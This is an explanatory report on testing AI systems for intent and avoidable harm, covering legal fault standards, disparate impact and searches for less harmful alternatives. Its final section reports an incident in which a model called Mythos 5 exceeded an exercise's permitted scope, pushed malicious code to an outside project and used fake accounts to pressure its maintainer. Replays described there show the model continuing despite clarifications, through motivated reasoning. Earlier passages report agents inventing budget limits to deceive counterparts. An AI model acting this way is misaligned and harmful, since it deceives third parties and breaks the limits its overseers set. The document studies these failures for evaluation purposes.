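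It can also be unclear where a means ends and a side effect begins. If the street is so narrow that a steady line of cars always blocks the driveways, treating the traffic and the blockage as separate looks like an excuse. A reasonable rule might be to give them separate nodes only if one could happen without the other. For example, there could be traffic without a blockage if "keep clear" markings let residents out between the cars.

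The remaining definition is of ulterior intent. An agent has it if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend a result, directly or obliquely, and has already committed itself to acting that way should the situation arise. A deployed planner with fixed rules easily meets the second condition. If its code sends cars down the street whenever the motorway is more than four minutes slower, it is committed to doing so before any jam occurs. A tester can therefore look for ulterior intent in the code before the planner causes harm. Ashton notes the awkward implication that a program that would commit a crime in some possible situation might already be committing an attempt when someone switches it on.

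### Four levels of fault for one blocked driveway

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted in part, grades fault as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Ashton uses these levels to grade responsibility for side effects. Purpose applies to intended results, and the other three depend on whether the person foresaw the harm and whether a reasonable person would have. The table applies the levels to the company that runs the planner, but only as a scale, because blocking a driveway with traffic is not normally a crime.

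| Level | What it requires | When it would fit the company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Staff sent traffic down the street to trap residents and put pressure on a town that had closed its roads |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A forecast showed blocked driveways nearly every weekday, and staff launched anyway |
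| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The forecast gave a one-in-three chance, and staff ignored a cheap fix |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of the risk | Nobody made a forecast, though a competent traffic engineer would have |

Ashton's own summary of recklessness is looser than the Code's, since it covers anyone who can foresee a harm and carries on. Nearly every launch would then be reckless, because engineers can always foresee some risk. The Code avoids this by requiring that the risk be unjustifiable, but somebody then has to judge whether the drivers' time was worth the risk.

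The company can become more culpable while the planner's behaviour stays the same. It may be only negligent on launch day, but after a month of residents' complaints it knows what happens every morning. The tester should therefore record when each piece of evidence reached the people who could have changed the planner.

### When the causal map is wrong

A finding about intention can only be as accurate as the causal map it relies on. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over, because in Louis's own map the uncle and the pedestrian were two people. An observer whose map showed only one person could easily conclude that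 he did intend it.

This philosophical worry also arises in practice, in one of Ward and colleagues' GPT-4 demonstrations. They asked the model to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user's message named the explosive in English and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was certain. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this all along, but given more weight to harmlessness once the message named the explosive. On the second explanation, they allow, the teaching may have been intentional.

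A tester can reduce this problem by making the outcome certain in several different ways and checking that each has the same effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a more direct intervention, modifying an agent's reasoning text or internal activations in a simple grid world to test how they affect the actions it selects. This could help show whether an agent's actions depend on the reasons it writes down.

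Some critics doubt that language models have intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many studies of AI "scheming" describe models as having beliefs and goals when the findings don't support it. It also argues that a model that can play many roles has no single identity that could hold an intention. This seems a good reason to limit any claim about intention to a particular model with particular instructions. The models that drove simulated tractors, for example, killed far more animals after researchers removed one line about morality from their instructions.

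### Systems that never represent the harm

If the planner's calculations include road segments and minutes but no driveways, it can't have intended to block a driveway under Ward and colleagues' definition. It also fails the requirement in Ashton's definition that it be able to observe or infer the result. These conclusions are reasonable for the planner but don't carry over to the company, whose staff know that people live on streets and may have known that this side effect was practically certain. The tester should therefore apply the definitions twice, once to the system and once to the people who launched it.

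Without the second inquiry, a developer could avoid findings of intent by building systems that don't predict harm. Ashton recognises this risk. An algorithm might underestimate the probability of a harm, and some algorithms predict no outcomes at all. An agent might even reduce its own future options to one, leaving itself no alternative.

The main legal reply is wilful blindness, a doctrine that lets courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Gervais and Nay argue that it could cover people who could test how an opaque AI system behaves under stress but decline to. They also argue that as evidence about AI agents accumulates, people who deploy them in risky settings will find it harder to deny being aware of the risk, which moves them from negligence towards recklessness.

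Wilful blindness requires deliberately avoiding knowledge, so a company that never suspected anything is at most negligent. Some rules also depend on purpose. Competition law, for example, often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. Ashton and Franklin point out that such laws cannot be enforced against algorithms if nobody is willing to attribute intent to an algorithm.

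### Attempts to measure intention

Ashton and Franklin consider the hardest case, a reinforcement learning system with no model of the world. Such a system learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and after training it just looks the action up. It can't predict what the action will do. They argue, without running experiments, that it can still intend outcomes, because its reward serves as a desire and training made it more likely to choose actions that brought reward. Human habits are similar, since people can do something intentionally without planning it each time.

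They concede that "belief" may be too strong a word for what such a system has, and suggest a test based on disappointment instead. It builds on the legal philosopher Antony Duff's idea that a person intends the effects without which the action would have failed. Many of these systems estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, so a tester could check which missing outcomes would leave the system with less reward than it estimated. A planner of this kind would be "disappointed" by a slow journey but not by a clear driveway. They conclude that attributing intentions to such a system may make sense only when it is considered together with its training environment, so an auditor would need the training data or simulator as well as the finished system.

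*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, replaces the yes-or-no finding of intent with a number. It first measures a system's agency over an outcome, which is the probability of the outcome if the system did its best to cause it minus the probability if it did its best to avoid it. The intention quotient then measures how far the system behaves as if it were aiming for that outcome. Values near 1 count as strong evidence of intent.

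Any measure of this kind can mistake a near-certain side effect for an intended one. Suppose the planner could lower the chance of a blocked driveway to 10% or raise it to 90%, so its agency is 0.8. In practice, the chance is 82%. If the quotient is the system's position between the two extremes, it is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.9. That looks like strong evidence that the planner intends to trap residents, when it is only saving time. Telling the two apart requires cases in which saving time and blocking driveways require different routes.

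Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system functions like an intentional actor in general. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose (working towards a stable objective)
- foresight (anticipating consequences)
- volition (starting actions that nobody asked for)
- temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions)
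- coherence (choosing steps that fit the goal and each other)

The average places the system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer oversight. In their example, a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, the second highest. They suggest that at that level a lawyer should approve the key clauses in its contracts.

The test has no results yet. Chiappetta and Mahari present it as a proposal, with provisional thresholds and unresolved questions about whether human scorers would agree. One weakness for people outside the objective is that a system could qualify for lighter oversight by foreseeing less harm. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest reducing foresight by, for example, limiting how far ahead a system plans. If the contract assistant scored 3 on every dimension and its developer cut foresight to 1, the average would fall to 2.6 and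 the assistant would drop to level 2, even though it would pursue its goals as persistently as before and anticipate less of the damage. Chiappetta and Mahari partly recognise this problem and suggest constraining long-running tasks when foresight is low and persistence is high. Reading the five scores separately therefore seems safer than relying on the average, but the scores describe the system's general capacities and can't show whether it intended any particular harm.

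Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on behaviour that courts treat as evidence of intent in people. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent usually responded to a failed command by trying a different approach, and almost never simply repeated the command. It never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In some of the trials counted as giving up, the agent had written complete code, but the obstacles prevented it from running. The agent succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once. Gervais and Nay attribute this to the agent having to abandon its first approach entirely.

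Fifty trials without a change of goal are decent evidence of persistence, although a true rate of change of nearly 6% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The success under the worst conditions is weaker evidence, because the fifty trials were divided among several levels of severity, leaving few at each. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, also built the experiment, ran it and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as a further sign of AI autonomy, but it is also a reason for a human to check the scoring.

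Persistence doesn't separate aims from means either, because an agent will retry a necessary step as stubbornly as it pursues its final goal. Ward and colleagues' test would instead give the agent a finished server at the start and check whether it stopped. The experiment also didn't measure damage to anyone else, so an agent that got round a port conflict by shutting down another user's program would have scored well for adapting.

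In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One had instructions to minimise cost and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. They reached agreement every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. They also misled each other in ways nobody had told them to, for example by inventing budget limits.

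Whether the buyer's agent intended to deceive again depends on the causal map. An invented limit lowers the price only if the seller believes it, so the false belief looks like a means to that end. But the agent may have been imitating how people negotiate in its training data, regardless of whether the seller would be fooled. A follow-up test could begin with a seller that already believes in the limit and says so. If the buyer's agent then stopped mentioning the limit, that would be better evidence of an intention to deceive than the hundred agreements.

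## Testing whether the objective required the harm

A company may never have intended to block a driveway and still have had an easy way to avoid it. The last step of the test therefore asks whether there is a feasible version of the system that loses at most ε on the objective and reduces the harm by at least δ. Such a version is an available alternative. Let V be how well a version does on the objective, and H the harm it causes. The harm done by the deployed version a was avoidable if some feasible version b satisfies

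V(b) ≥ (1 − ε) × V(a) and H(b) ≤ H(a) − δ

Suppose the deployed planner saves 1,000 driver-hours a day and adds 600 cars to one street, while an alternative saves 980 driver-hours and adds 150 cars. The alternative saves 2% less time and adds 450 fewer cars. Assuming that reduction is large enough to matter, the harm was avoidable if a 2% loss is tolerable, but not if the limit is 1%.

The percentage depends on what the company counts. If the planner's users spend 40,000 hours a day on the road, the alternative's extra 20 hours increase that total by 0.05%, which is within the 1% limit. A tester can avoid this problem by stating the trade-off directly. Twenty driver-hours is 1,200 minutes, so drivers would lose a combined 2 minutes and 40 seconds or so for each car kept off the street.

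Somebody has to decide whether that loss is too much. The company has a reason to set ε at zero and the residents have a reason to set it high, so neither should set it alone. A legislature or regulator that answers to both is a better choice, and it should set the limit before anyone has measured the alternatives. If nobody has set a limit, the tester can report the result under several. The company's past conduct may also help in choosing one. If it accepted a 3% loss last year to cut its server costs, it can't easily argue that 2% is too much to lose for the residents' sake.

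### Disparate impact

American discrimination law has used a test like this for decades. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into employment law in 1991.

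*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes the three steps of a discrimination claim. Suppose a lender's model turns down a woman for a loan. She must first show that the model approves women less often than men. The lender can then justify the model by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting who will default. Even if the lender succeeds, she can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap in approval rates.

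The third step is the available-alternative test, but the law has never had a settled value for ε. As Black and colleagues recount, some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, which makes ε zero. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" was enough. The federal housing department rejected equal effectiveness as too strict for housing. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders some interest revenue. The 1991 statute doesn't help much, because it defines the alternative by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, which was unclear.

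Disparate impact is also narrower than the general test. It protects groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, in areas such as employment, housing and credit, so people can't rely on it just because they live on a busy street.

It also usually measures a gap between groups, which is not the same as harm. Suppose the planner sends 600 cars down one street and none down the next. Sending another 600 down the second street would close the gap without helping anyone. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, uses this kind of "levelling down" objection to argue that indirect discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes, not because rates are unequal. If that is right, δ should measure the reduction in harm to the people affected, and a smaller gap should count only if harm also falls.

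### The federal retreat

The US government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact. According to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, an executive order of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from guidance, regulation and enforcement. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department made a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department's final rule does the same for healthcare (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

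Lending rules had included disparate impact since 1977. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it, effective 21 July 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

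The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion addressed to the EEOC, gives the fullest statement of the government's reasoning. It argues that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. Among its examples is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination. The opinion concludes that an employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also concludes that the alternative must be equally effective. Under these standards, the alternative that saves 980 hours would fail if the planner's case were an employment case.

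The worry about incentives is reasonable, since an employer who fears a lawsuit over a gap may well hire by race to close it. But the opinion's remedy goes far beyond preventing that, because it would also protect an employer who refused an improvement that would cost almost nothing.

The doctrine still exists, however. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves the employment statute, Title VII, unchanged and does not end private or state-law claims. Workers can still bring cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns hiring software. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading of the lending statute.

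The Title VI changes may matter more. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency that provides the money is responsible for enforcing Title VI against unequal effects. If that agency drops the doctrine, nobody else can easily enforce it instead. In the paper's example of the hospital that used the health-risk score, the enforcer would probably have been the health department.

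State law fills some of the gap. Leung (2026), writing about compliance for lenders, says California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise disparate impact in lending. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, cite New Jersey's guidance on algorithmic discrimination as one of the official statements that firms should look for less discriminatory models.

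### A duty to search

A rejected applicant would struggle to find an alternative model, because the lender has the data, the existing model and the engineers. Black and colleagues argue that the lender should therefore have to look for one before it deploys a model with unequal effects.

Their argument relies on model multiplicity, the finding that many different models usually perform about equally well on the same task. Take ten loan applicants, five men and five women, of whom three men and three women would repay. One model approves all three of those men but only one of the women. Another approves two of each. Both make two mistakes, so both are 80% accurate, but the first approves 60% of men and 20% of women, while the second approves 40% of each. (The second model also turns down a man who would have repaid, so the smaller gap is not free for everyone.)

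A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model and may never notice it. Black and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" if an equally accurate one with a smaller gap was available. Under their proposal, the company would have to show at the second step that it had made a reasonable search for such a model, and claimants could still propose an alternative it had missed.

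The duty would require a company to collect or infer the demographic data it needs, measure gaps before and after deployment, search for better models, decide when to adopt one, and record why it stopped searching. Developers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so also comparing the versions' gaps should often cost little. Black and colleagues would expect a company to make any change that pays for itself, follow the best practice in its industry, and spend more when the gap is larger. The company could not use money already spent on a bad model as an excuse.

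The best real example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loans. It agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White ones. The monitor then tried different combinations of inputs and training settings. It set ε from the uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure. Upstart had accepted a model whose true performance could lie anywhere within a certain range, so the monitor treated any alternative within that range as good enough, and it found several. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy.

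The search succeeded but didn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about ε. It also took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Both problems support Black and colleagues' view that companies should search before deployment. They also suggest that a duty to search won't achieve much unless someone other than the company sets ε.

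Because of multiplicity, even a limit of zero may leave some alternatives, so Black and colleagues define them strictly, as equally accurate models. The federal demand for equal effectiveness may therefore exclude fewer models than it seems to. The harder conflict is over whether the search for alternatives is lawful. Black and colleagues say that comparing models by their racial effects is lawful because it doesn't make any decision about an individual depend on race. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, an employer could break the law by choosing the model with the smaller racial gap. This conflict doesn't arise for the route planner, since choosing a design to protect residents from traffic doesn't involve race.

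### Testing for improvement on both counts

Auerbach and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether an alternative exists. The analyst splits the data at random, builds a candidate model on one part, and tests it on the other. The candidate must do better for both groups and reduce the gap between them, and all three improvements must be statistically significant. The analyst can also require improvements of a particular size or allow a given loss of accuracy, so the test works with different values of ε and δ.

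They applied it to the hospital's health-risk score, using data on 48,784 patients. Each candidate had to enrol about 3% of patients, as the hospital's system did, and could not use race. They measured accuracy by the average number of active chronic conditions that enrolled patients had in the following year, because the programme was for people with serious needs. The table gives averages over seven random splits for one type of candidate, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

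| Chronic conditions per enrolled patient | Hospital's system | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| White patients | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The candidate found sicker patients in both groups, so it narrowed the gap without serving either group worse. The average gap fell by about 82% in these splits. Allowing for chance, the data support a reduction of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. This is strong evidence that the hospital's purpose did not require the disparity. Standard methods produced the candidates, so the improvement was not hard to find.

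A different approach is to estimate the whole frontier, meaning the set of models that cannot be made fairer without becoming less accurate, and test whether the deployed model lies on it. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops such a test. The test requires outcome data for everyone, which lenders lack because they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the test to such cases.

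### Why gains need fresh data

An alternative can look better on the data that produced it and still be useless in practice. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, a claimant measures accuracy on a lender's old records and the gap on its recent applicants. A rule that approves every recent applicant, but only those people in the old records who repaid, has perfect accuracy and no gap. It beats the lender's model on both measures, even though no lender could use it.

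Ordinary searches have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the company tries 100 versions of the planner that each actually add 600 cars a day, and its measurements have a standard deviation of 40. The best-looking version will appear to add only about 500. Measuring that version again would expose the error, because the new result would be near 600.

Laufer and colleagues tested this with two public datasets. They repeatedly took 100 similar models, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one part of the data, and checked it on another part. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen models still had smaller gaps on the second part. With decision trees, the gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the 100 models, with no significant loss of usefulness to the firm. With random forests, the gap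 was 0.6 to 1.0 points smaller than average, and usefulness rose slightly. With logistic regression, it was 1.7 points smaller, but usefulness fell. On German credit records, a much smaller dataset with little gap to begin with, they found no significant reduction.

Even on the Adult data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on fresh data only 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the method. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves better. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected alternative could be evidence against a company, while Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for this. It is probably sensible to ask what the company's tests showed when it chose the model.

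A further difficulty for a court is that the claimant may have seen all the data by the time of a trial. Laufer and colleagues would have the court ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on future cases, and be more suspicious of a complicated model than a simple one. They also distinguish blame from remedy. A court should use the data available before deployment to decide whether the company did wrong, but it makes sense to use all the data to decide what the company should do next. If a year of traffic data reveals a better planner, the company should probably adopt it, even if nobody could have expected the company to find it before launch.

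An analyst who wants to find an alternative could also cheat by splitting the data repeatedly and reporting the most favourable result. Auerbach and colleagues therefore recommend taking the median result over several splits and halving the usual threshold for significance. They prove that, with enough splits, this procedure is harder to manipulate than a single split.

### How far to search, and for what

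An alternative that passes on fresh data shows that the harm was avoidable, but failing to find one doesn't show that the harm was necessary. Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge that their test may find no improvement because there is too little data or because the method that proposed the candidates was too weak. A critic and a company can therefore always disagree about whether the company has searched hard enough.

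Mathematical results give some help in deciding when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they show that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get very close. If the law requires an alternative to be better by at least some δ, a company that has come within δ of the best possible model can stop, because nobody could produce an alternative that meets the requirement. Real companies don't have full information, so the result supports setting a minimum improvement more than it provides a practical rule for stopping.

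Laufer and colleagues also weaken the defence that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other would repay. Score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves. By their formula, a model with no gap between the groups can score up to 0.8, so only a lender that already scores higher would have to lose accuracy to close the gap. A lender would score higher if, for example, it approved over 90% of good borrowers and under 10% of bad ones, and few are likely to be that accurate. However, the formula shows only that a no-gap model with this score exists for someone who already knows who will repay, not that a lender could build one.

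An alternative can also fail once people react to it. If the planner's new version is slower, some drivers may switch to a competitor that still sends them down the residential street, and the 150 extra cars might become 400. The harm would then be harder to avoid than it appeared in the original comparison.

A more basic objection is that the test accepts the objective as given. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always relative to a chosen proxy. In the hospital data, when Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by patients' expected costs instead of their illnesses, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that no improvement was possible. So the disparity was avoidable for a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients, but the test could not show that it was avoidable for a company that wanted to predict spending.

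A narrow enough objective can therefore make almost any harm look necessary, which is why Black and colleagues want courts to make companies justify their measure of performance instead of deferring to it. Repeating the comparison using the intended objective won't help if that objective is the problem. If a landlord's pricing program is meant to charge the highest possible rents, every alternative that spares the tenants may fail the test.

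### Reasonable alternative design

Product liability law has a similar test for the design of goods. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of this law, which has influenced many state courts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Someone who loses a finger to a power saw might show, for example, that a $15 guard would have prevented the injury.

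This differs from disparate impact in ways that would help the residents. It doesn't depend on membership of a protected group, and it can cover bystanders who never bought or used the product. The alternative also doesn't have to perform equally well. Courts weigh its cost and any loss of usefulness against the harm it would prevent, so in effect ε grows with δ. Giving up 20 driver-hours a day might be unreasonable if it keeps ten cars off a street, but reasonable if it keeps 450 off. A fixed limit would treat both cases alike. Without one, though, a company can't know in advance exactly how much performance it must give up.

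The residents would still find it hard to win such a case. Product liability mainly compensates people for physical injury and property damage, and being stuck in a driveway for a morning is neither. The claimant also usually has to propose the alternative design, which is much easier for a saw that anyone can take apart than for a planner whose code and traffic data belong to the company.

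## Testing AI agents for harm to outsiders

A route planner can only choose among routes, but an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions on a computer, can do most of what a person could do from the same keyboard. Suppose a resident asks an agent to get the through traffic off her street. It could write to the council, or it could open fifty accounts with the map company and report a fake road closure, which would send the cars past the school on the next street. Nobody listed the second option in advance, so nobody scored it or ruled it out.

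Part of the agent's objective is an instruction in words, and the resident's instruction doesn't mention fake accounts or schools. Whether the agent avoids harming the school therefore depends on the assumptions it learned in training. The tester has to find out how much weight the agent gives to people its instructions don't mention.

Agents make this easier in one way, because they leave a record of each action, its result and usually the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Unlike with a human suspect, the tester can cut the record off just before the agent opens the first account, add a sentence about the school, and let the agent continue. If the tester does this 25 times with the sentence and 25 times without it, any difference between the two rates beyond chance is due to the sentence.

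### An exercise that reached a real developer

The best-documented replays followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026. The institute had been running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and had switched off the usual cyber safeguards.

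XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven models made a total of 122 attempts, and that in 10 of these they took 19 actions on the real internet that the exercise didn't permit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and inferred that the target network might be using software from a public project. It submitted malicious code to the project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model offered reassurances and tried again, and it stopped only when its run reached the maximum length. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating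 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The model deceived the maintainer to get the flag, but it was unclear whether it thought the maintainer was a real person. In its reasoning, it called the people involved "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers did not yet know when the model understood that its actions were real. If it had sincerely believed they were not, telling it the truth should have stopped it.

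The exercises were also partly at fault. In some, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack it anyway in 7 of 10 such attempts. The harmless alternative was to report that the exercise was broken. The institute would surely have preferred that, but a report scores nothing if only the flag counts, so a tester who took the instruction literally would find no alternative.

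### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed this case. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its record with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the results of Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

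The edits added as many as 16 clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the flag. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The clarifications did not change the attack rate, and with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay.

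They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%, but the ban clearly had a large effect.

These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake, because a model that was only misinformed should have changed its behaviour when given the information. They are more consistent with a realised objective of finishing the task unless someone forbids it than with one that gives much weight to the maintainer's interests. As with the planner that uses a residential street despite a small penalty for passing homes, the tester can conclude that the weight was low but not that it was zero.

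Before the replays, the researchers replaced misleading words such as "personas" in every version of the summary, so even the version with no clarifications was more accurate than the original. This makes the model's persistence more striking. But the edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps, so the model was working from contradictory notes. The clarifications were also added in bundles, so the replays can't isolate the effect of any one of them. This hardly matters for the attack rate, which didn't change even with all 16.

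The replays' starting point is a bigger limitation. Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer by then, so the replays measure how often it failed to stop, not how often it would have started. The distinction seems to matter because, according to XenoSpectrum's summary of the analyses published in October, recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. "Continuing the attack" also includes preparing for another harmful step, and all the replays came from the same original run.

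Stopping didn't fully protect the maintainer either. Järviniemi and colleagues ran ten models through the same replays, and when a model stopped, it typically didn't undo what the original agent had already done.

### What the model said when asked

The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries but asked it about the maintainer instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, it began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It could therefore draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but its attack rate stayed the same.

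This doesn't prove that the model had the harm in mind while attacking, because the question itself draws attention to it. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of attacks, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Under the Model Penal Code, going ahead after such reasoning looks more like recklessness, while never considering the harm looks more like negligence.

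The results also depended on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes in situations where they frequently attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models, Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of replies, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. In 17% of replies, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes the exercise authorised the attack. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign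 of a simulation, although the actual year was 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every invalid reason they identified supported carrying on. They may have missed invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was real, since that belief was true and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easy to overlook. Their other evidence is stronger. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Its claims that the maintainer was simulated also became more frequent as the attack went on. Another Claude model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these attacks, and judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 cases and in favour of one in a single case.

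### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic analysed the incident separately, using different methods. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic agreed with the institute that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved far better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models had recognised that they were being tested.

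In July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises, and said Claude had apparently mistaken the targets for part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. By then it had run its own replays, which produced different results for each model.

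In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library, writing repeatedly that nothing around it was real. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it correctly believed was real, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model attack significantly less often.

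The original records alone might have misled a reader about how to prevent each attack. Clearer information about what the exercise authorised would have helped with Opus 4.7, even though its behaviour looks worse because it had identified its target as real. Correcting the facts did little to prevent Mythos 5's attack, although the model appeared to be confused about them.

The third incident shows the danger of relying on a single run. An internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic replayed the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

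Anthropic's explanation for the improvement in newer models has some experimental support. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training hadn't included. However, less biased reasoning doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks, and Anthropic found no definite root cause for what Mythos 5 did. METR, an independent evaluator, is reviewing these incidents and the institute's.

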